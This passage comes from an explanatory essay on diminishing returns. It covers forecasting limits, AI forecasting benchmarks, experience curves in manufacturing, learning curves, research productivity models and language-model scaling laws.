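Vonich and Hakim used GraphCast to challenge the two-week limit. They ran a forecast for a past date, compared it with what had happened, calculated how to adjust the starting state to reduce the error, and repeated this many times over increasingly long periods. For 732 starting times in 2020, the adjustments cut the squared error at ten days by an average of 86 percent. For 61 of these, they fitted the starting state over 32 days, and the forecasts stayed useful for 27.5 days. Vonich and Hakim suggest that small-scale errors may affect large weather systems only weakly, in which case the networks' slow error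 growth would be realistic.

This method, however, requires knowing the future weather. Much of the improvement also seems to come from adjustments that compensate for GraphCast's own faults rather than correct the starting state. When the adjusted states were given to Pangu-Weather, the error at four days fell by 21 percent, compared with 62 percent in GraphCast. Vonich and Hakim say nobody yet knows how to find such starting states in real time. Even with hindsight, longer forecasts needed finer adjustments, and beyond 14 days the researchers had to use numbers with more digits. The case for a limit near two weeks still looks stronger to me than the case against it, though both rely heavily on models.

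### Elections, wars and other world events

People who forecast elections or wars have no equations to run and no measured doubling time for their errors. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* that such forecasts have a high irreducible error (error that no forecaster could remove) and that trained people are already close to that minimum. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections.

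The Brier score, a common way to score forecasts, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If the evidence supports a probability p and the forecaster states q, the expected score is p(1 − p) + (q − p)², and only the second term depends on skill. For an event with a 70 percent chance, a perfect forecaster has an expected score of 0.21 and one who says 60 percent has 0.22, so perfect judgement would improve the second forecaster's score by less than 5 percent.

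However, a small gain in Brier score can be worth a lot of money. Suppose a prediction market sells a contract for 60 cents that pays a dollar if the event happens. A trader who knows the true chance is 70 percent expects to make 10 cents on each contract, a return of about 17 percent. The irreducible part of the score depends on the evidence available. If further research justified raising the forecast from 70 to 90 percent, the expected score would fall from 0.21 to 0.09.

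Trained people forecast much better than others. Barbara Mellers and colleagues found in 2015 that superforecasters, the top performers in forecasting tournaments, could tell which events would happen as reliably 300 days ahead as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead. This shows that ordinary forecasters were well short of any limit, but it doesn't show how close superforecasters were to one.

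AI systems have quickly caught up with skilled human forecasters. In February 2026 the forecasting platform Metaculus (2026) reported that its professional forecasters were still ahead, and projected that AI would pass them by mid-2027. In July the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI systems had probably reached parity with skilled human forecasters on ForecastBench, its regularly updated set of questions, meaning that their performance could not be statistically distinguished (Telling the Future, *Tetlock Among the Machines*, 2026). On 5 September an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time (Hindustan Times, *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*). Other AIs came second and fifth out of hundreds of entrants, and people came third and fourth.

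The Cup is weaker evidence than it sounds. The winner among hundreds of entrants has usually been lucky as well as skilled, and three places in the top five mean less if many entrants were AIs. A ranking also doesn't show how far ahead the winner was. Telling the Future, whose author works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, compares recent tournaments to exhibition matches and warns against concluding that AI is necessarily as good as human forecasters.

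Prediction market winnings are another kind of evidence. FutureSearch, the company whose AI came fifth, had gained 6 percent since June on a $100,000 portfolio. One of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months, the sixth-best return in the market's history. But with many traders, the most successful would look impressive even if luck explained much of the difference between them.

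Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction has therefore survived so far, since matching human forecasters isn't meaningfully outperforming them. But the speed of the improvement is evidence against human performance being a natural limit. If trained people are near the limit, AI scores should level off soon after passing theirs, so continued improvement beyond what chance would explain would mean the limit was further away than Narayanan and Kapoor thought. Scores from around the time AI passes people aren't enough to tell whether it will level off or keep improving.

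They are also weak evidence on whether the returns to *reasoning* are logarithmic. Larger language models account for much of the progress, but developers have also combined models from several companies, bought data that general-purpose models can't easily access, and rerun their systems on past questions to find better instructions. Telling the Future estimates that an AI can do in half an hour the research and analysis that would take its author a week. Much of that work is finding new information, which Sourbut deliberately excluded from the question about thinking harder. To measure the return to reasoning alone, researchers would have to give a system a fixed set of documents and vary only how long it worked on them.

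AI systems that do well on ordinary tournament questions may do less well on the questions that matter most to governments. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* accepts that specialised AI systems now equal or beat top human forecasters on standard questions, and puts general-purpose models about six months behind them. But officials choosing a policy need conditional forecasts, such as how crime would change if a city cut its police budget. When the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions about a year earlier, they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. Experts who spoke to Astral Codex Ten thought that AI was still behind the best superforecasters on conditional questions, and expected gradual improvement.

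## Manufacturing experience and practice

In manufacturing, the output measured is usually the cost of making one unit. In 1936 the aeronautical engineer Theodore Wright published a study showing that the cost of building an aeroplane fell by a roughly constant percentage each time the total number built doubled. Engineers and economists call this pattern Wright's law, or the experience curve.

The formula is Y = aX^b, where Y is the cost per unit, X is the number of units made so far, a is the cost of the first unit and b is a negative number. Each doubling of X multiplies the cost by 2^b, so the percentage saved per doubling, called the learning rate, is 1 − 2^b. Engineers still use this formula for planning. *Extension of the fusion power plant costing standard* (2026) applies it to the magnets and lasers of fusion plants.

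*The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement* (McNerney, Farmer and colleagues, 2009) gives 20 percent as a typical learning rate, which means that the 200th item costs 80 percent as much as the 100th. At this rate b is about −0.32, and halving the unit cost takes about 3.1 doublings of cumulative output, an 8.6-fold increase. A manufacturer that has made 1,000 units will have made 8,600 by the time its unit cost halves, and 74,000 by the time it halves again.

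The accountant James R. Martin distinguishes two versions of the law. Wright's describes the average cost of all units so far, and a later one describes the cost of each additional unit. If the average cost of X units is aX^b, the total is aX^(1+b), and the next unit costs about (1 + b) times the average, or 68 percent here. After the first few units, the average cost and the cost of the next unit fall by the same percentage each time cumulative output doubles.

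The table shows the same progress on four scales, for a product whose first unit costs $100.

| Units made so far | Cost per unit | Saving on the first unit's cost | Units per $100 | Halvings of cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100 | $0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 10 | $48 | $52 | 2.1 | 1.07 |
| 100 | $23 | $77 | 4.4 | 2.14 |
| 1,000 | $11 | $89 | 9.2 | 3.21 |
| 10,000 | $5 | $95 | 19.4 | 4.28 |

The saving can never exceed $100, so returns in dollars saved are bounded. The number of units that $100 buys grows as a power of output, with an exponent of 0.32. Of these three measures, only the number of times the cost has halved, which is a logarithm of cost, grows logarithmically with output. If a "gain" means a fixed percentage off the cost, Wright's law therefore implies that the output required grows exponentially with the number of gains. Ten halvings would take about two billion times the original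 output.

### Experience or the passage of time

Moore's law, the main rival to Wright's law, began as an observation about computer chips. *Moore's Law revisited through Intel chip density* recounts that the number of components on a chip doubled every year at first and later every two years. Chip makers needed a growing research effort to keep this up. Researchers now use the name for the broader claim that a technology's cost falls by a fixed percentage every year. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, applied this version to 53 technologies, each with its own rate.

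If Moore's law is right, waiting is enough to make technology cheaper, but if Wright's law is right, someone has to manufacture the technology for its cost to fall.

*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) compared the laws using records of 62 technologies, from chemicals to transistors, that covered between 10 and 39 years each. It fitted each law to the data before a given date, forecast the costs after that date and measured the error. Wright's law gave the most accurate forecasts, and Moore's law was only slightly less accurate. The errors varied about ten times more between technologies than between laws.

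They also tested a law in which only current annual output matters, as it would if all savings came from economies of scale. Its short-range forecasts were worse, which suggests that experience adds something beyond scale, but the difference was small. A formula that combined Wright's and Moore's laws fitted past data well but forecast so badly that they dropped it from the comparison.

Wright's and Moore's laws perform similarly because production usually grows exponentially. If cumulative production doubles every three years, roughly the pace of solar panels when Nagy and colleagues wrote, and each doubling cuts the cost by 20 percent, the cost falls by about 7 percent a year. A forecaster could attribute that fall to either production or the passage of time. In general, if cost falls exponentially at rate m and cumulative production grows exponentially at rate g, cost follows Wright's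 law with an exponent of −m/g. Devendra Sahal pointed this out in 1979, and Nagy and colleagues found that exponents calculated this way closely matched those they measured.

The two laws would give different forecasts if the pace of production changed. If production began doubling every 18 months, Wright's law would predict that costs fall about 14 percent a year, while Moore's would still predict 7 percent. If instead a factory that had made a million units then made 100,000 a year, its next doubling would take ten years and the one after that twenty, so under Wright's law its costs would fall ever more slowly. But the 62 records contain few such cases. A follow-up, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), again found Wright's law only slightly more accurate, and the two laws' forecasts usually erred in the same direction by similar amounts.

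Neither law supports precise long-range forecasts. Nagy and colleagues used Moore's law and solar data through 2009 to project the cost of electricity from household panels. They expected 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with a typical error range of 3 to 12 cents, and 2 cents in 2030, with a range of 0.4 to 11 cents.

### Does experience cause the fall?

Higher production can lower costs, but lower costs can also raise production, because people buy more of a product when it gets cheaper. Outside inventions can also lower costs whatever a factory does. Suppose, as an extreme case, that experience has no effect on costs, outside inventions cut them by 7 percent a year, and production doubles every three years. An analyst who plotted cost against production would then measure a spurious learning rate of 20 percent.

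According to *Limits to green growth and the dynamics of innovation* (2019), the economist William Nordhaus argued that ignoring outside innovation generally biases estimates of learning upward. He put realistic exponents between 0 and 0.5 in size, which corresponds to learning rates between 0 and 29 percent. That range is wide enough to include both the typical published rate and almost no learning.

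The Second World War provides better evidence, because the US military's demand for weapons depended mostly on the fighting rather than on price. *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, 2022) uses an unusually large collection of wartime production records. Production rose and then declined, according to a summary by INET Oxford, where two of the researchers work. Experience and time therefore didn't increase in step the way they do in most peacetime industries. The paper attributes the fall in costs about equally to growing experience and to progress that would have happened anyway.

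If the same equal split held for a product with a measured learning rate of 20 percent, experience alone would cut its cost by about 11 percent per doubling. Halving the cost through experience would then take 74 times the cumulative output, rather than the 8.6 times the raw curve implies. Wartime factories were under exceptional pressure to produce, so the split may not apply to solar panels or batteries. The study is still good evidence that experience causes some of the fall in costs, and the researchers conclude that governments can lower the cost of critical technologies by stimulating demand for them.

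### Trial and error in the factory

John Muth's *Search Theory and the Manufacturing Progress Function* (1986) proposes that Wright's law arises because manufacturers try production methods at random from a fixed pool and switch whenever they find a cheaper one.

Suppose costs in the pool are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the current method costs c, the next attempt has a probability c of beating it, and a successful attempt halves the cost on average. A success takes an average of two attempts at a cost of 0.5, four at 0.25 and eight at 0.125, so each success takes about twice as many attempts as the last. The exact average cost after t attempts is 1/(1 + t), which approaches a power law in which each doubling of attempts halves the cost.

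That is much faster than the usual 20 percent. Cheap methods have to be rarer for costs to fall more slowly. If the share of methods costing less than c is c^γ, halving the cost takes 2^γ times as many attempts. With γ = 3 this is eight times, close to the 8.6 in the worked example. The power law depends on this assumption about the cheapest methods, because how fast the best of many samples improves depends on the distribution.

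Muth's theory also explains some departures from Wright's law. The formula 1/(1 + t) falls by only a third between the first attempt and the second, so progress starts more slowly than the later trend would imply. Improvements come irregularly, and they stop once the manufacturer has found the cheapest method in the pool.

McNerney and colleagues extended this to products with many interacting parts. Their example of a part is moving a box across a room, which a factory might do with a forklift and later with a conveyor belt. Switching to the belt could force changes to the steps before and after it. In the model, each part affects d parts, including itself. At each attempt, the manufacturer picks a part at random, draws new costs for all d parts it affects, and accepts the change only if their total cost falls.

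With d = 3, a large cut in the total usually requires several low draws at once. If costs are again spread evenly, an attempt is one-eighth as likely to halve the total for the three parts as to match it. Cost therefore falls as t^(−1/(γd)) in the long run. The table uses γ = 1.

| Parts affected by each change (d) | Fall in cost per doubling of attempts | Attempts needed to halve the cost |
|---|---|---|
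| 1 | 50% | 2 times as many |
| 2 | 29% | 4 times |
| 3 | 21% | 8 times |
| 4 | 16% | 16 times |
| 10 | 7% | 1,024 times |

Having more parts only lengthens the slow start, while the connections between parts determine how fast the cost falls in the long run. If some parts have more connections than others, the parts that improve most slowly eventually make up most of the cost. When a single part is the bottleneck, the cost can stay flat for a long time and then drop suddenly.

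Bottlenecks can arise without complicated connections. Wright found that labour costs fell much faster than raw material costs, which fell by only about 5 percent per doubling of cumulative output, though material costs may have been close to a floor. At 5 percent per doubling, cumulative output must grow nearly 12,000-fold to halve a cost. If labour and materials each made up half the cost of the first plane, and labour costs fell by 20 percent per doubling, labour would make up less than a quarter of the cost of the hundredth. As production continued, the overall rate of decline would approach the materials' 5 percent.

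McNerney and colleagues suggest testing their theory by mapping the connections in real products and comparing the maps with past rates of improvement. But γ is hard to measure separately. A learning rate of about 20 percent fits a product with three connected parts if γ = 1, but it fits Muth's single part equally well if γ = 3. The theory also needs a count of attempts to improve, and cumulative production is only a proxy for that count.

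More importantly, neither model includes any reasoning. The manufacturer draws new costs at random and remembers only its current ones. McNerney and colleagues say that an intelligent designer should do better, and that reducing the connections between parts might speed up improvement. Going from four connected parts to two, for example, would mean that each halving of cost took four times as many attempts instead of sixteen. A designer who could do this would change the exponent, which may help far more than making attempts faster. So Wright's law is evidence of diminishing returns to trial and error, but rather weak evidence about the returns to reasoning.

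### One person practising

People also get faster at a task as they repeat it. Newell and Rosenbloom, in *Mechanisms of Skill Acquisition and the Law of Practice* (1981), compared two formulas for this improvement. In the power law, the response time after N trials is α + βN^(−r), where α is the fastest time the person can reach, β is the possible improvement and r is the learning rate. In the exponential law, it is α + βe^(−rN).

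Under the exponential law, each trial removes the same share of the remaining gap. If 100 trials halve it, 1,000 trials leave about a thousandth. Under the power law, each halving takes several times as many trials as the one before, so improvement is slower but goes on for much longer.

Newell and Rosenbloom examined 15 experiments, on tasks ranging from motor skills to problem solving, and averaged the participants' times in each. The power law fitted better than an exponential in all 15, and psychologists came to treat it as a law of behaviour. In 2000, Andrew Heathcote, Scott Brown and Douglas Mewhort fitted both formulas separately to each participant and condition in 17 sets of data, and the exponential fitted better in most cases.

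Averaging can explain the conflict. Suppose one learner's gap halves every 10 trials and another's every 100.

| Trials | Fast learner's gap | Slow learner's gap | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 26 | 0.16 | 0.84 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 200 | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.13 |

The average gap takes 26 trials to halve, then 74, then 100, although each learner's gap halves at a constant pace. This happens because both learners improve early on, but later only the slow one does. With a wide enough mix of learners, the slowdown continues. If learning rates follow an exponential distribution with mean m, the average gap after N trials is exactly 1/(1 + mN), the same form as Muth's cost curve, even though no individual learner follows a power law. In principle, a factory's total cost could fall in the same way if it combined many parts whose costs fell exponentially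 at different speeds.

Learners who drop out can distort an average too. In *Cognitive and skill acquisition trajectories in school-based music education*, the average share of correct answers rose from 65.6 percent on students' first practice of a pitch to 72.7 percent on their thirtieth. But only about 12 percent of the practice records reached thirty attempts, and the students who kept going may have differed from those who stopped.

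In *Refining the Law of Practice* (2018), Evans, Brown and colleagues reanalysed the 17 data sets with methods that penalise formulas for flexibility. They also added "delayed" versions of both laws, in which learning starts slowly. An exponential form fitted best in 15 sets, and the delayed power law fitted best in two on mental arithmetic. The standard power law was never the best fit. For one person learning a sequence of key presses, the power law implied an implausible eventual time of 0.11 seconds, while the exponential implied 1.7 seconds.

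Even the delayed exponential fits poorly when people change their method. In an experiment by Timothy Rickard, participants checked sums such as F + 9 = O by counting through the alphabet, until they began to remember the answers. In 71 percent of the practice records, the switch produced a sharp drop in response time. In around half of all records, participants also occasionally returned to slow responses. Evans and colleagues concluded that their smooth curve did not describe these data adequately.

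## Research effort and the rate of discovery

Researchers rarely need to solve the same problem twice, unlike factory workers or people practising sums. Once someone has proved a theorem, nobody needs to prove it again, so any diminishing returns to research must come from the problems that remain.

The philosopher Nicholas Rescher argued in his 1978 book *Scientific Progress* that returns to research are logarithmic. According to Cotton-Barratt, he started from the observation that first-rate discoveries had accumulated linearly over time while the resources going into science grew exponentially. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nicholas Rescher* describes a more general version, in which knowledge is the logarithm of the available information. Doubling a field's papers from one thousand to two thousand would then add as much knowledge as doubling them from one million to two million.

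Rescher derived the general version by measuring a finding's significance as the percentage it adds to existing information. Adding up percentage increases produces a logarithm whatever the findings are, so this version is true more or less by definition. The historical claim could be false, but testing it requires a way to count first-rate discoveries. Rescher's evidence included Nobel Prizes, whose number stays about the same each year however fast science advances.

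In *Rescher's Principle of Decreasing Marginal Returns of Scientific Research*, Wagner-Döbler (2001) compared the number of first-rate contributors to nineteenth-century mathematics and physics with the total number of people working in each field. The logarithmic law held except in each field's early phases, when a square-root law fitted better. Under a square-root law, quadrupling the total number of contributors doubles the number of first-rate ones. The returns also fluctuated a lot, which he took as a sign that science advances in cycles.

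Rescher's explanation was that scientists exhaust what their instruments can reveal and then need more expensive ones. But Wagner-Döbler found no difference between physics and mathematics. Mathematicians don't need expensive instruments, so instruments can't be the whole explanation. The mathematics result is also closer than most to evidence about reasoning alone, though Cotton-Barratt doubts that counting contributors is a good way to measure progress.

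### Problems of unknown difficulty

Cotton-Barratt reached the same law from theory, in a series of essays from around 2014, before he knew of Rescher's work. He starts with a single problem, such as designing an economical fusion reactor, and assumes that it is solved completely when total spending reaches some threshold and that spending achieves nothing before then. Nobody knows the threshold even to within a factor of ten, so he treats it as equally likely to fall within any doubling between a lowest plausible value x and a highest plausible value y. The chance of success by the time spending reaches z is then log(z/x)/log(y/x).

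Suppose x is $1 million and y is $1 billion. Each doubling of spending adds about 10 percentage points to the chance of success, whether from $1 million to $2 million or from $500 million to $1 billion. If the first $100 million fails, the next doubling has a 30 percent chance of succeeding, because only one factor of ten remains before $1 billion. But that doubling costs another $100 million, so each extra million adds far less to the chance of success than the first million did.

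This reasoning applies only when people know very little about the problem. If the work includes a routine part that will certainly cost $100 million, spending the first million has no chance of solving the problem. If a slow method is sure to work for $1 billion, much of the probability is at that figure.

Suppose a field has one problem that takes a year of work, one that takes two years, one that takes four and so on, all equally valuable. Researchers who solve the easiest first finish ten problems in 1,023 years of work, and the eleventh takes another 1,024. Each doubling of total effort therefore solves one more problem. With a hundred problems at each level of difficulty, each doubling would solve a hundred more. If problems are spread evenly over orders of magnitude of difficulty, those within each doubling of difficulty take about as much work as all the easier ones together.

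Cotton-Barratt shows that returns can be close to logarithmic even if researchers don't know in advance which problems are easy. He modelled 100 problems, each 5 percent harder than the one before, with researchers dividing their effort equally among those still unsolved. Raising total effort from 1,000 to 2,000 units cut the value of an extra unit by a factor of 1.4, compared with 2 under logarithmic returns. With 200 problems, which cover a much wider range of difficulty, the factor was 1.9. The model assumes that harder problems aren't systematically more valuable and that no single discovery is worth more than all the rest.

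Returns are logarithmic when each doubling of difficulty brings the same number of new problems. If each doubling brought 1.5 times as many as the last, returns would follow a power law, and doubling the effort would raise the number solved by about 29 percent. If each brought half as many as the last, returns would be bounded. Nobody can list a field's unsolved problems by difficulty to see which case applies. Cotton-Barratt points to drug approvals in the United States, which have risen roughly linearly despite exponentially growing resources, but he acknowledges that a shortage of easy discoveries may not be the only reason.

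### Eighteen times as many researchers

The best-known attempt to measure the returns is *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020), which divides the growth rate of a technology by the number of people working to improve it and calls the result research productivity. It generally estimates the number of people by dividing research spending by the wages of skilled workers. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find*, which disputes the paper's interpretation, gives the formula as productivity growth = research productivity × number of researchers. If 1,000 people once raised crop yields by 2 percent a year and it now takes 2,000, research productivity has halved.

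Bloom and colleagues found that sustaining Moore's law, the doubling of chip density about every two years, takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s, so research productivity has fallen by the same factor. Slate Star Codex's *Is Science Slowing Down?* (2018) discusses their crop data, in which research grew between 6-fold and 24-fold, depending on what counts as relevant, while soybean yields kept rising by about 1 percent a year and growth in corn yields seemed to slow. Bloom and colleagues also found that research productivity fell in medicine, based on new drugs and years of life saved from diseases such as cancer, and in most of the individual firms they studied.

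These declines depend on measuring output as a percentage growth rate. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a short commentary on the paper, questions that choice. If chip density doubled every two years for forty years, it rose about a millionfold. With 18 times as many researchers, each one was adding over 50,000 times as many transistors per chip as their predecessors had. Percentage growth is still a reasonable measure for economists, because they want to explain why incomes grow by a roughly steady percentage. But the finding that each percentage improvement takes more people is compatible with each person contributing more in absolute terms.

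Slate Star Codex argues that we should by default expect exponentially growing inputs to produce steady progress. A lone experimenter discovered phosphorus in the 1670s by studying his own urine, while element 117 took a custom-made isotope of calcium and an international team of theorists. It would be very strange if one person could still discover each new element in the same amount of time.

### Jones's equation

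Charles Jones, one of the four economists (and not the Andy Jones who trained the Hex programs), had proposed a formula for this kind of progress in 1995. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* writes it as

Ȧ = δL^λ A^(1−β)

where A is the level of technology, Ȧ is the speed at which it rises, L is the number of researchers and δ is a constant. The exponent λ is at most 1 and allows for duplicated effort. If λ is 0.5, doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by only 41 percent, because some of them repeat one another's work or have trouble coordinating. The exponent β describes how much harder ideas become to find as technology advances. If β is zero and λ is 1, a fixed number of researchers produces a fixed percentage growth rate, which is the benchmark that Bloom and colleagues use.

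Dividing both sides by A gives a growth rate of δL^λ/A^β. For this to stay constant, L^λ must grow as fast as A^β, so each doubling of research effort must come with λ/β doublings of technology. This ratio is the returns to research effort, r. More precisely, r is the number of doublings of technology that one doubling of *cumulative* research effort yields, but when effort grows exponentially, current and cumulative effort soon double equally often. (*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* uses the letter r for a different quantity, 1 + λ − β.)

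Suppose λ = 1 and β = 2, so r = 0.5, and 100 researchers initially raise technology by 5 percent a year. The middle columns show what happens if the number of researchers grows by 10 percent a year, and the last column shows what happens if it stays at 100.

| Technology level | Researchers | Growth per year | Growth per 100 researchers | Year reached | Year reached with 100 researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
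| 1 | 100 | 5% | 5% | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 400 | 5% | 1.25% | 14 | 30 |
| 4 | 1,600 | 5% | 0.31% | 28 | 150 |
| 8 | 6,400 | 5% | 0.08% | 42 | 630 |

The growth rate stayed constant even though research productivity had fallen by a factor of 64. With a fixed staff, technology would keep improving, but the third doubling would take 480 years.

In this model, technology grows as a power of cumulative research effort, with exponent r. Returns are logarithmic only when measured in doublings of technology, just as Wright's law is logarithmic only when measured in halvings of cost. Cotton-Barratt supposes that each breakthrough in a factory cuts costs by a fixed percentage. If the number of breakthroughs grows logarithmically, costs then follow Wright's power law.

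The size of r varies widely between fields. Over forty years, chip density doubled about 20 times while the number of researchers doubled about 4 times, so r was around 5. Soybean yields growing at 1 percent a year would complete about 0.6 of a doubling in the same time. Compared with a 6-fold to 24-fold increase in research, that gives an r of only 0.1 to 0.2. These rough calculations credit all progress to the researchers counted, but errors in the counts are unlikely to explain a gap of more than twentyfold. By Bloom and colleagues' definition, ideas got harder to find in both fields, but a doubling of research still produced far more progress in chips. Economists have since estimated r for AI software, where it affects whether AI could accelerate its own development.

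Historical trends alone can't distinguish duplicated effort from ideas getting harder to find. An r of 0.5 could mean λ = 1 and β = 2, or λ = 0.5 and β = 1, and both fit the same steady growth. A sudden change in effort would distinguish them. If a government doubled the number of researchers overnight, growth would double if λ = 1 but rise by only 41 percent if λ = 0.5. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites Bloom and colleagues as evidence that the exponent on A is well below 1 in traditional industries. When it is below 1, growth slows unless research effort keeps rising.

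### Counting ideas

Research effort and output are both hard to measure. Research budgets include spending on failed projects and other products, while chemists who help improve chips may not be counted as chip researchers. Simple counts of output also ignore quality, since they give a slightly altered version of an old drug the same weight as a cure for a common cancer.

The shape of the returns can depend on the quality threshold. In nineteenth-century mathematics, Wagner-Döbler found constant or increasing returns when he counted new formulas, theorems and axioms, but diminishing returns when he counted first-rate contributors. In general, returns grew more slowly the higher he set the standard. So minor results can accumulate quickly while major ones arrive slowly, and counting only theorems would miss the slowdown.

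Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, use patent data to challenge the pessimistic view. They assembled records of patenting by all US firms and separated how many ideas research produces from how much growth those ideas produce. Coughter, who summarised the study for the US organisation SSTI, reports that the records link patents to research spending, employment, payroll and sales from 1977 to 2021. Patents per unit of research input rose on average, and the relation between a firm's patent growth and its productivity growth stayed fairly steady. But the growth that remained after accounting for patents declined.

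Firms can split one invention into several patents, or file patents mainly to use in lawsuits, so more patents don't necessarily mean more ideas. But if the typical patent had become much less valuable, the link between patents and growth should have weakened, and Fort and colleagues found little sign of that. A 2025 version of *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* also found little evidence of a general decline in high-quality patenting. The link could still exist partly because fast-growing firms can afford more patent lawyers.

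If Fort and colleagues are right, slow economic growth is weak evidence that research has become less productive. Coughter lists other explanations researchers have proposed for slow growth, including fewer new businesses, more concentrated markets and knowledge spreading less easily between firms. This problem does not affect the chip result, because Bloom and colleagues measured the density of the chips themselves.

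### New fields

A new field can make easy discoveries available again. In the example where each problem takes twice as long as the last, the eleventh problem in a field takes 1,024 years of work, which would be enough to solve the first ten in a new field. Cotton-Barratt expects returns to be better than logarithmic at the start of a field and possibly worse near its end, which is roughly what Wagner-Döbler found for early mathematics and physics. A study that follows one product for decades, as the chip study does, will therefore miss researchers' best option of working on something else.

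Growth from new fields should show up in figures for the whole economy, though. US productivity growth has been fairly flat while research spending has risen, so growth per researcher has fallen even with new fields included. Fort and colleagues' results suggest that the reason may lie outside research.

Over a much longer period, progress has sped up. *Where I have landed on “ideas getting harder to find”*, a post on the Progress Forum, accepts that ideas are getting harder to find, but argues that people have also become better at finding them and have put more total effort into the search. It treats the slowdown of the past fifty years as an aberration. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* describes a 1993 study in which Michael Kremer found that over the last million years the population's growth rate was roughly proportional to its size. In Jones's account, better technology supported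 more people, who then found more ideas, so technology could grow exponentially even though each idea was harder to find than the last.

That feedback requires the number of researchers to keep growing. Countries can sustain this growth for a while by moving people into research from other jobs, but the share of the workforce in research can't exceed 100 percent. Once the share and the population both stop rising, Jones's equation implies the pattern in the table's last column, unless something other than people can do the research.

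## Training larger AI models

Whether AI systems can take over research depends partly on how much they improve as developers spend more on training them. Researchers have measured this improvement in language models over many orders of magnitude, and the results form unusually smooth curves.

A language model learns by predicting text. At each point in a passage, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and training raises the probability of the token that actually comes next. If the model gives that token a probability p, its loss there is −ln p. Researchers average the loss over text the model hasn't trained on. An average loss of 6 means the model typically gave the right token a probability of e^(−6), or about 0.25 percent. A loss of 3 means about 5 percent, and a loss of 0 would mean perfect prediction.

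In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI reported in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* that the loss, L, falls as a power of the computation used in training, C, with an exponent of about 0.05, so L = aC^(−0.05). Ord calculates in *The Scaling Paradox*, published by Forethought, that halving the loss from 6 to 3 takes twenty doublings of computation, a factor of about a million.

| Computation | Loss | Typical probability of the right token |
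|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0 | 0.25% |
| 100 | 4.8 | 0.85% |
| 10,000 | 3.8 | 2.3% |
| 1,000,000 | 3.0 | 4.9% |
| 1,000,000,000,000 | 1.5 | 22% |

The loss follows a power law with a small exponent, not a logarithm. Each hundredfold increase in computation cuts the loss by about a fifth, so from a starting loss of about 6, the first three reductions are 1.2, 1.0 and 0.8. If the relationship were logarithmic, every reduction would be 1.2, and the loss would reach zero after about five hundredfold increases. The two curves are hard to tell apart over two or three orders of magnitude.

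In Kaplan's results, loss also falls slowly as the other inputs grow. Halving it takes about 2,000 times as much text, or about 8,000 times as many parameters (the numbers inside the model that training adjusts), provided nothing else is in short supply. Ord told 80,000 Hours that developers have already increased computing power a millionfold and halved the loss once. The next halving would take another millionfold increase, and he thought the one after that was probably out of reach.

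### The loss that training can't remove

Kaplan's formula has no floor, so with enough computation the loss would approach zero. That can't be right for real text, because nobody could predict every next word of a novel. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published a formula with a floor in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. Researchers usually call it the Chinchilla law, after the model the team trained:

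L = E + A/N^0.34 + B/D^0.28

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and A and B are constants. E, about 1.7, is the irreducible loss, which would remain even with an infinitely large model and infinite data. The other two terms make up the reducible loss.

Training computation is roughly proportional to N × D. If the developer splits it optimally between the two, the reducible loss is inversely proportional to about the 0.15 power of computation, so halving the loss takes about 90 times as much computation. In 2024 Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, re-estimated the formula from the same experiments and got exponents of about 0.35 and 0.37, which would lower the factor to about 50.

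The millionfold figure is therefore the increase in computation needed to halve the *total* loss under Kaplan's formula. Suppose a model has a loss of 2.7, of which 1.7 is irreducible. By the Chinchilla law, a millionfold increase in computation would cut the reducible part from 1.0 to about 0.12 and the total to about 1.8. Kaplan's formula predicts a total of 1.35, which is less than the irreducible loss.

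Ord points out that the Chinchilla curve bends away from a power law and concludes that this makes the scaling even worse. He is right about total loss, because returns are bounded. But no model could remove the irreducible part of the loss, and returns on the rest are much better than Kaplan's exponent implies.

Hoffmann and colleagues also corrected Kaplan's advice about how to use more computation. Kaplan's results implied that developers with ten times the computation should train a model 5.5 times as large on only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann's results implied that they should multiply both by about 3.2, which meant that developers had been training models too large for the amount of text they used.

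### Why the exponents might be small

One explanation, which Utkarsh Sharma and Kaplan proposed in 2020, is geometric. A model has to predict cases that fall between the examples it has seen, and its predictions are more accurate when those examples are close together. Halving the distance between neighbouring examples takes twice as many examples if they lie along a line, four times as many if they cover a flat surface, and 2^d times as many if they vary in d independent ways.

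If the error is proportional to that distance, the loss is inversely proportional to the 1/d power of the amount of data. Kaplan's exponent for data, about 1/11, would then correspond to examples that vary in about eleven independent ways, or dimensions. If the pattern between examples is smooth, the error falls faster than the distance, so the same exponent would correspond to more dimensions.

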